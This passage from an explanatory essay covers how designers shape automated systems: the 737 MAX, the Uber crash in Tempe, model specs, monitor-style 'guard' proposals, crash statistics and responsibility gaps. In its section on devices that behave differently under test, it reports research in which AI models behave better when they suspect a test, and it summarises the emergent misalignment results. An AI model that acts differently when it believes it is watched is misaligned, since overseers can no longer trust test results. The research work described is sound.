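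Boeing's correction changed both decisions. According to Air101 (2019), a senior FAA official told Congress that the new MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that otherwise it would operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The same misaligned sensor, with its error of 21 degrees, would have kept the new MCAS off, so the pilots would have flown without its help but would not have had to counteract it.

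MCAS also had a human fallback, since Boeing expected pilots to recognise a malfunction and respond correctly. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the hazards. The board's chairman pointed out that the crews had faced several alarms and alerts at once.

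A fallback that depends on pilots works better if they know what the machine does, but telling them costs money. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and planned to play the system down. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. Playing down MCAS therefore suited Boeing and its customers' budgets but left pilots and passengers with the risk.

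By the car standards' terms, the misaligned sensor was a malfunction, and MCAS did what its designers had built it to do with that reading. But functional safety includes planning for malfunctions, so the decision to rely on one sensor was also a failure of functional safety. Replacing the sensor would have made that plane safer for the time being, but every other 737 MAX would still have had the same rule.

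### The Uber crash in Tempe

In the 737 MAX crashes, a bad decision made a faulty sensor reading far more dangerous. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman without any reported failure in its sensors or systems. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

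The test was within the operating domain Uber had chosen. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that domain included darkness, town roads and speeds up to 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour, but excluded heavy rain and snow. The software would not start outside a mapped route, and the operator was responsible for judging the weather.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

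| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for, and where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle; no predicted path | Drove on at about 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
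| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still and partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Found it could no longer steer around her, and held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit her at about 63 kilometres an hour. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. The NTSB traced this to two design choices. The software predicted an object's path partly from the usual goals of objects in its category, and for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, those goals did not include crossing the road. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's category, so each time it relabelled her, it lost the evidence that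 she had been moving steadily towards the car's lane.

Uber could foresee that its cars would meet pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators routinely met people crossing this way. The company had trained its operators for such encounters but had not given its software a matching goal.

Other settings determined what the car did once it recognised an emergency. It waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it added this delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. The software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could have managed about 9 on that road, and it limited how quickly the braking could build up. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the car would only slow down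 gradually, rather than brake as hard as the limits allowed to reduce the speed of impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these settings mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her. Braking within Uber's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres, so even this gentle braking could have saved her if the software had predicted her path by then. At 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left, it was too late to stop within those limits. Even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit her at about 56 kilometres an hour, because the braking would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber allowed it to build up four times as fast. With that setting and the same maximum braking, the car would have hit her at about 37 kilometres an hour.

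Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensor performance, and Volvo was testing its own product, but in tests on a closed track the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

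The remaining protection was the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But it also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more test cars. Supervisors could have checked camera footage to see whether operators were paying attention, but they rarely did.

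Suppressing false alarms may be reasonable if something else will deal with a real emergency. In Tempe, the operator was supposed to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began, and the company did little to check that she was paying attention.

Uber later removed the delay, kept an object's past positions when its category changed, and allowed the software to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This supports the NTSB's account of which settings mattered. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong.

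### Options left out of the Moral Machine

Public discussion of the choices designers make for self-driving cars has often been about a different kind of case. In the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, a car must either hit some pedestrians or crash into a barrier and kill its passengers. Participants chose who should die based on details such as the victims' ages and sex, and the researchers estimated how much each characteristic affected their choices.

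Kuipers calls this choice a "Deadly Dilemma" and thinks the survey models it badly because it starts the scenario too late. Before the car met the pedestrians, the road narrowed and the car was going too fast to stop for anything that might appear. At this "upstream decision point" it could have slowed down, and nobody would have had to die. Similarly, driving instructors teach students to slow down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, because a child may be running after it.

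A driver already facing the dilemma cannot go back and slow down, but her instructor, or the designer of an automated car, can prepare for it in advance. Kuipers therefore sees the framing of the options as part of the designer's job. In his 2018 article, he adds that near misses are far more common than true dilemmas and usually offer a third option. A car could learn from near misses to recognise the earlier point at which it should have acted.

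An obvious objection is that a dilemma could still happen, however rarely, so the designers must decide what the car should do. Kuipers answers that by then there are only two terrible options, and that the moral choice is to design the car to avoid such situations. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the car will do something even if its designers refuse to decide. It is more convincing as advice about priorities, since a designer could probably save more people by spending a month on where the car should slow down than on whom it should hit.

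In the survey's scenarios, the car's brakes have also suddenly failed, which weakens the suggestion that the software should simply have slowed down earlier. But the maker could have made an earlier, safer decision about a tool, by giving the car a second braking system or having it check its brakes before setting off.

Slowing down earlier still means balancing some people's safety against other people's convenience, since a car that slows beside every parked van makes its passengers late. The designers have to decide on that balance for every street the car uses. In Tempe, too, the important decisions came before the final second, and one of them was not to give the car the option of braking to reduce the harm.

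### When designers cannot list the options

A self-driving car chooses only among combinations of steering and speed, but no one can list everything a language-model agent might write or do. So developers train the agent to have general dispositions, such as checking with the user before deleting files, and publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, ranks the instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's own basic rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. A shop can therefore restrict its customer-service assistant to questions about orders, and a customer can't lift the restriction. Defaults, such as the assistant's tone, rank last, and both developers and users can change them.

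Anthropic relies more on judgement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but otherwise mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to weigh them. Anthropic worries that narrow rules could teach the wrong general lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people.

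This worry has some experimental support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The code was as insecure as before, but the model seems to have learned a different disposition from it. The experiment used deliberately bad training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

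Most of the seven settings reappear in these documents in a looser form. Anthropic suggests that the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. This resembles setting a threshold, since a cautious answer protects against the few who mean harm but inconveniences everyone else. Anthropic also covers handing decisions back to a person, advising that the best time to pause and ask is generally just before a potentially destructive action.

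The documents also set out whose interests come first. A business can limit what Claude does for its customers, but Claude should still tell them what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic asks Claude to consider legal or reputational harm that its conduct might cause the company, but otherwise to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. Users cannot easily check whether training has achieved this, but they can at least point to a passage in the documents if an answer seems to favour Anthropic.

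A published document describing how an agent should behave can again help people tell a malfunction from an inadequate design. If the agent deletes a user's files without asking, a reader can check whether the document required it to ask. If it did, the training failed. If the document allows the deletion, the user's complaint is about the intended behavior, and they can raise it with the people who wrote the document.

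Developers still decide what to train on, what to reward, which tools an agent can use and when a person must approve its actions. Requiring approval can change how much the other decisions matter. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same agent-written code. A programmer who reads the code before accepting it will probably notice a mistake. If the agent installs it without review, nobody may notice until the program fails, so users need stronger evidence about the agent and about how bad a failure would be. Developers can require a review even when they can't guarantee that the code is correct.

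Developers cannot promise that a model will follow the document in every case. OpenAI has said in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic acknowledges that its training is imperfect and that a model could have bad values or mistaken beliefs, so it asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct it, generally above its other ethical judgements. But the model also has to learn this priority in training, which could fail here too. Limits outside the model, such as withholding a password, do not depend in the same way on what it has learned.

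### Building an instrument without goals

Developers who cannot guarantee which goals an agent will pursue could try to build a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern machine learning, and colleagues, argues for this approach. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty.

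Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower blood pressure. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would consider the theories that fit the evidence and give her a probability. It would have no goal that depended on whether she prescribed the drug. Bengio and colleagues fear that systems trained to imitate people or to earn rewards may pick up unintended goals, including self-preservation, and may deceive people to achieve them. A system with no goals would have no such reason to mislead the doctor.

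They also suggest using the Scientist AI to guard other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guard would block the action if that probability was too high. This would let companies keep using agents while an instrument checked them.

Some of the main objections predate the proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that companies will prefer systems that act, because waiting for a person to read and carry out advice is slow and expensive. He adds that agents will be better at answering questions, since deciding what data to collect or what to calculate next is itself a kind of action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a program built only as a tool could still be dangerous if it searched very widely for solutions, because it might find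 a plan that met the user's request in a harmful way the user had not foreseen.

Branwen's point about cost is a good reason to doubt that everyone will give up agents, but the guard is meant for a world where some people keep using them. His point about data is harder to answer. A Scientist AI might learn more slowly if it could not choose its own experiments, but letting it choose them would give it some of the decisions its designers had wanted to keep for people. It would also be easy to make a Scientist AI part of an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to make her rich and have another program carry out each answer.

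Even if a guard worked perfectly as an instrument, people would have to decide what counts as harm and how probable harm must be before the guard steps in. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guard wrongly blocks one in 100 of them. The company's staff would have to deal with 100 false alarms a day and would be tempted to raise the threshold. Uber made its car wait a second before braking for a similar reason.

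## What testing can show about a tool and about a chooser

Manufacturers test climbing ropes by ruining some of them. Under the European standard, a laboratory repeatedly drops an 80-kilogram weight tied to a sample rope, which must hold at least five falls. No shop would sell that rope afterwards, so a climber buys one that has never held a fall and trusts it because other ropes from the same batch passed the test.

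Suppose a maker tests 59 ropes picked at random from a large batch, and they all hold. If 5% of the batch were bad, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. The maker can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the batch is good. A climber would want far better odds, but showing in the same way that at most one rope in 1,000 is bad would mean ruining 2,995 ropes. Measuring how much force each rope can take requires far fewer. If twenty ropes all break at between 21 and 23 kilonewtons, and the worst fall produces 12, even this small sample is strong evidence that the other ropes will hold, as long as the factory made the whole batch in the same way.

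Laboratory testing works for a rope because the rope's strength stays much the same between the factory and the cliff, apart from wear, and because the testers know what load to apply. Being tested also doesn't change how the rope behaves, so it holds a steel weight the same way it would hold a climber.

A self-driving car can break all of these conditions. Its company can replace the choice rule overnight, and nobody can list every situation the car will meet. The information its software takes in from its surroundings may also include signs that someone is testing it. Laboratories can still measure how often the car's sensors and other components fail, but they need another way to find out how well it chooses.

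### How many miles without a death

One option is to drive the car on real roads and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, calculates how far the car would have to drive to show how reliable it is.

Let R be the rate of deaths per mile that the car's makers want to show it stays below, and let n be the number of miles driven. If the true rate were R, and every mile were equally risky, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − R)ⁿ. For a very small R this is almost exactly e^(−Rn). A more dangerous car would have an even lower chance of such a clean record. To claim with confidence C that the car's rate is below R, the makers need this chance to be no more than 1 − C:

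e^(−Rn) ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ −ln(1 − C) / R.

Americans' driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With that as R and a confidence of 95%, the distance is

2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

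The 95% means that a car as deadly as the average human-driven car would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the tested car has a 95% chance of being safe. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before a car went on sale, that it was safe enough.

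The formula ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives anywhere. Test driving is better judged by how much it adds to that confidence. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. A good car has an 82% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a bad one has a 14% chance, so a clean record multiplies the odds that the car is good by about six. Someone whose earlier knowledge of the car made them 50% sure that it was good should now be about 86% sure, while someone whose earlier knowledge made them 90% sure should now be about 98% sure.

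### What the driverless miles show

Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In one, a Tesla driver caused a pile-up in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates that crash to January 2025. In another, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and died. The third happened in Dallas, after the period the mileage covers. If the first two deaths count as failures, the formula requires about 578 million miles.

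Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare death rates, so it compares injuries and airbag deployments. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure covers passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the kinds of non-freeway roads Waymo uses. Waymo weights that figure toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it because the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

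Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises its main results. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead, and one of its comparisons was with people driving newer cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis, which it describes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

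| Analysis | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Waymo's peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | A similar group | 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | About 25 million | Insurance claims against drivers of 2018–2021 models | 86% fewer claims for property damage; 90% fewer for injuries |
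| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same places | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes |

The size of the benefit depends on what researchers count. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so both figures could be right. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

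The comparison group also matters. The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a lift from a careful, sober friend needs a comparison with careful, sober drivers. Waymo says it cannot readily make that comparison from crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

In an independent preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes had no passengers, which left fewer people to injure. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, against 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures concern how bad the crashes were, not how often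 they happened. On the general issue of empty cars, Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. This is a good answer for the comparison as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle. That ratio might be misleading if these cars cause such crashes by braking abruptly, but IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026).

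All of these analyses except the one based on insurance claims use crash reports that the companies write themselves. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than people do, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

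### Why more miles do not settle the matter

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company defends combining them by saying that recent miles make up most of the total and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Combining them is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has reduced crashes so far. But a passenger tonight depends on the latest version, which may have driven very little. If one update in 100 introduces a serious flaw that the company's tests miss, she cannot be more than 99% sure that this morning's update is free of one, however far the old version drove.

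Updates meant to fix a problem need testing too. In late 2025, Waymo updated its whole fleet after its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the federal road-safety regulator later began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update.

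Driving in new places can also expose faults that earlier driving could not. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where it had driven relatively little. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and closed ramps. Millions of miles of careful driving on city streets would not have revealed this fault. Waymo went back to freeways that summer, but California banned its cars from them after further incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

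A second recall in that report followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying a police officer directing traffic when something briefly hid the officer from view. An engineer could easily test for this now, but probably would not have thought of it beforehand.

Other road users also change their behaviour as they get used to the cars. The economist Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people who know a car will always stop for them have less reason to wait at the kerb. Some changes are deliberate, as when residents of Santa Monica obstructed driverless taxis to protest against two charging stations. As a fleet grows, its cars will also meet each other more often, which they rarely did in the early miles.

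The formula also treats each mile as a separate trial, so that a mistake on one street doesn't make a mistake on the next any more or less likely. That is roughly true of human drivers, who make different mistakes. If one driver misreads a sign at a closed ramp, the driver behind may well read it correctly. All the cars in the June recall had the same fault, so any of them might have made the same mistake at the same ramp. If an unusual road layout appears across a whole city in one night, a fleet can go wrong in many places before anyone corrects it. If the correction works, the company can then fix every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

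### Devices that behave differently under test

A car that meets new conditions on the road normally still works the way it did in its tests. Volkswagen, however, sold diesel cars with software that changed how they ran during testing. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the software detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

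Repeating the official test would never have exposed the excess emissions, because the cars passed it every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote this behaviour into the software, so the deception was theirs. AI models can develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment in which they trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users or quietly breaking a rule. The models took far fewer covert actions after the training, but they also more often wrote in their reasoning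 that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they did. The researchers then changed how much the models' reasoning treated the situation as a test, and this affected the models' behaviour. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

Anthropic reported related evidence in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This method is useful because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence what it does. However, the method depends on how well researchers can identify the right activity, and suppressing that activity may have other effects on the model.

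Test results could be misleading if an agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in one task out of 100, except when it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten. In 1,000 test tasks, the testers should expect one deletion instead of ten, and there is a 37% chance that they will see none. If they see none, the formula would let them claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent does this in fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000, when the true rate in use is 10 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this, because the agent would recognise most of those too.

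Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, or check how the agent behaves in real use, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the diesel cars on the road. But testers who watch real use will find some failures only after they have affected someone, and watching may involve reading users' private work.

### Safety cases

Since no single kind of test is enough, engineers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, explains what such an argument should cover for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer has to state its claims, show how the evidence supports them and have someone independent assess the result. It must also choose measurements that would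 reveal, once the vehicles are in use, that a claim was wrong. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

A developer might claim that its car will not hit cyclists in heavy rain. To support this, it could argue that the car detects cyclists, predicts where they will go, leaves them enough room and pulls over if the rain becomes too heavy for its sensors. Each part needs its own evidence. Engineers can spray water on the sensors in a laboratory, simulate thousands of encounters with cyclists, and repeat some of them on a test track to check that the simulator is realistic. If cars on the road later begin braking late for cyclists, the developer has to reconsider the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

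Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. Before releasing each new version, it decides whether the version is safe enough by checking it against criteria it has set for hazards in the vehicle, its driving and its operation. The crash record then shows whether those decisions have been sound. This answers the objection about old mileage, provided the checks are good.

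An outsider still has to take parts of a safety case on trust:

| Part of the case | What an outsider can check | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Whether it includes known kinds of crash | That the engineers looked hard for others and wrote down what they found |
| Simulations and track tests | Published methods and results | That the simulator resembles real roads, and that the developer reported the bad runs |
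| Criteria for release | Whether they seem strict enough, if the developer publishes them | That nobody relaxed them to meet a launch date |
| Software version | Very little | That the version on the road is the one the developer tested |
| Independent assessment | Who did it, and sometimes a summary | That the auditor was competent, saw what mattered and felt free to object |

The list of hazards is the hardest of these to check, because it fails by leaving hazards out. Developers who follow ISO 21448 search for unknown dangerous situations, but nobody can prove that a search has found them all. The auditor's independence is also in doubt, because the developer usually pays for the audit and may decide what the auditor can see. If a regulator could demand records, less would have to be taken on trust, but its staff would need to understand the system well enough to know what to ask for.

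Safety cases can also fail because their authors already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished the plane's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, and the independent adviser did not check their work properly. A company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same assumption.

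## Who answers when a machine's choice does harm

A company can prepare an honest safety case for a self-driving car and still miss the situation in which the car kills someone. Suppose its cars overtake cyclists safely for years, until one hits and kills a cyclist towing a trailer, a situation none of the engineers had thought to test. The cyclist's family may want an explanation, an admission of fault, compensation, and a change that prevents another death. Different people or companies may owe them these things, since someone can owe compensation without being to blame, and the person to blame may be unable to pay.

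### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm that learning machines do. He starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't expected to explode.

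Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer is at fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say she wasn't steering, and the programmer can say his method was sound and the software acted on what it had learned on Mars.

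His general argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own choice rule, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The operator often cannot supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
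4. So for some of the harm these machines do, neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible, and nobody else had more control than they did.

Matthias illustrates the second step with lifts in a skyscraper that learn by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but the lifts have to make mistakes to learn. For the third step, he discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. The software is needed because no expert is available, so there is no expert to check its diagnoses.

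He doesn't think we can solve the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs. He concludes that we have to find some other way to deal with the gap, both morally and legally.

The second step fits his lifts better than it fits most self-driving cars. Companies usually freeze a car's choice rule before releasing it, so they decide which version is on the road and can withdraw it. But the engineers may still not know what the car will do when it meets a bicycle with a trailer. A weaker version of the argument applies to cars too, because the company controls where and when they drive but cannot foresee every choice they make.

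### What the company could foresee

An obvious reply is that designers choose to release a system they can't fully predict. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its cars will seriously injure someone about once every 10 million miles, and it plans to drive 100 million miles next year. It can't predict who will be hurt or where, but it should expect about ten serious injuries. It can reduce that number, for instance by keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain or waiting for a better version.

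In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. This is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. We blame a drunk driver for setting off even though he doesn't know which junction he will fail to stop at.

In another footnote, Matthias grants that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers. He calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what a lift does on a given day. But it may be the main point for the cyclist's family, who would want to know why people at the company decided the car was ready.

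This reply will not always identify someone to blame. If human drivers would have caused a hundred serious injuries over the same distance, and the company searched hard for faults, releasing the cars may have been the right decision. The company would then be like a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation that was worth attempting. It could still owe the family an explanation and compensation.

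### Assigning responsibility by role

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars have a limited kind of agency, but denies that this creates a gap in responsibility. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he argues that such a car acts together with people and under their authority. He compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. Even if the child does most of the work, we hold the adult responsible, because the adult initiated the robbery and supervises it.

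Nyholm identifies who is responsible by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows and who can change how it works. A driver who is supposed to watch the road and can take over at any moment bears much of the responsibility. If the company monitors and updates its cars, and the person inside only names a destination, the company is mostly responsible.

Assigning responsibility by role works better than asking who could have predicted a self-driving car's last choice, but only if people can carry out their roles. A company could name a passenger the "supervisor" of a car that gives her half a second's warning to take over, but she would not have the control that justifies holding her responsible.

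Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain their own part in it. A doctor may have followed a program's advice without understanding it.
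- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision, for instance because a government office relied on software whose workings the supplier keeps secret.
- **Active responsibility:** people who could have prevented the harm did not know that this was their job, or lacked the skill or motivation to do it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single legal or technical remedy to close all four gaps. In the trailer case, a recording of what the car detected would help the company explain the crash, but it might show that nobody had been careless. Giving an engineer the job of looking for unusual bicycles could have prevented the crash, and would have made it easier to tell afterwards whether someone had failed to do their job.

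A company that assigns these roles before releasing a car makes Matthias's gap much smaller. The remaining cases are those in which everyone took proper care and a person was still hurt. Such cases existed long before machines could learn, as his own sandstorm example shows, and we can compensate the victims without finding someone to blame.

### How blame reaches the wrong place

More often, someone does deserve blame, and talking about the machine as an agent makes that person harder to find. Ryan's warning that such talk diverts responsibility is an old one. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how readily people blame the computer, as when a bank clerk explains an error or a student excuses a late essay. The excuse sounds plausible because computers now do jobs that people used to do, and we blamed those people when the jobs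 went wrong.

Nissenbaum objects that when a bank clerk blames the computer for an error, people stop looking for who was responsible. The clerk may be right about the cause, but someone wrote the program, someone tested it and someone at the bank decided to rely on it. When many people were involved, each can also blame the others. She recommended holding the producers of consumer software strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm their products cause even if nobody could show they had been careless.

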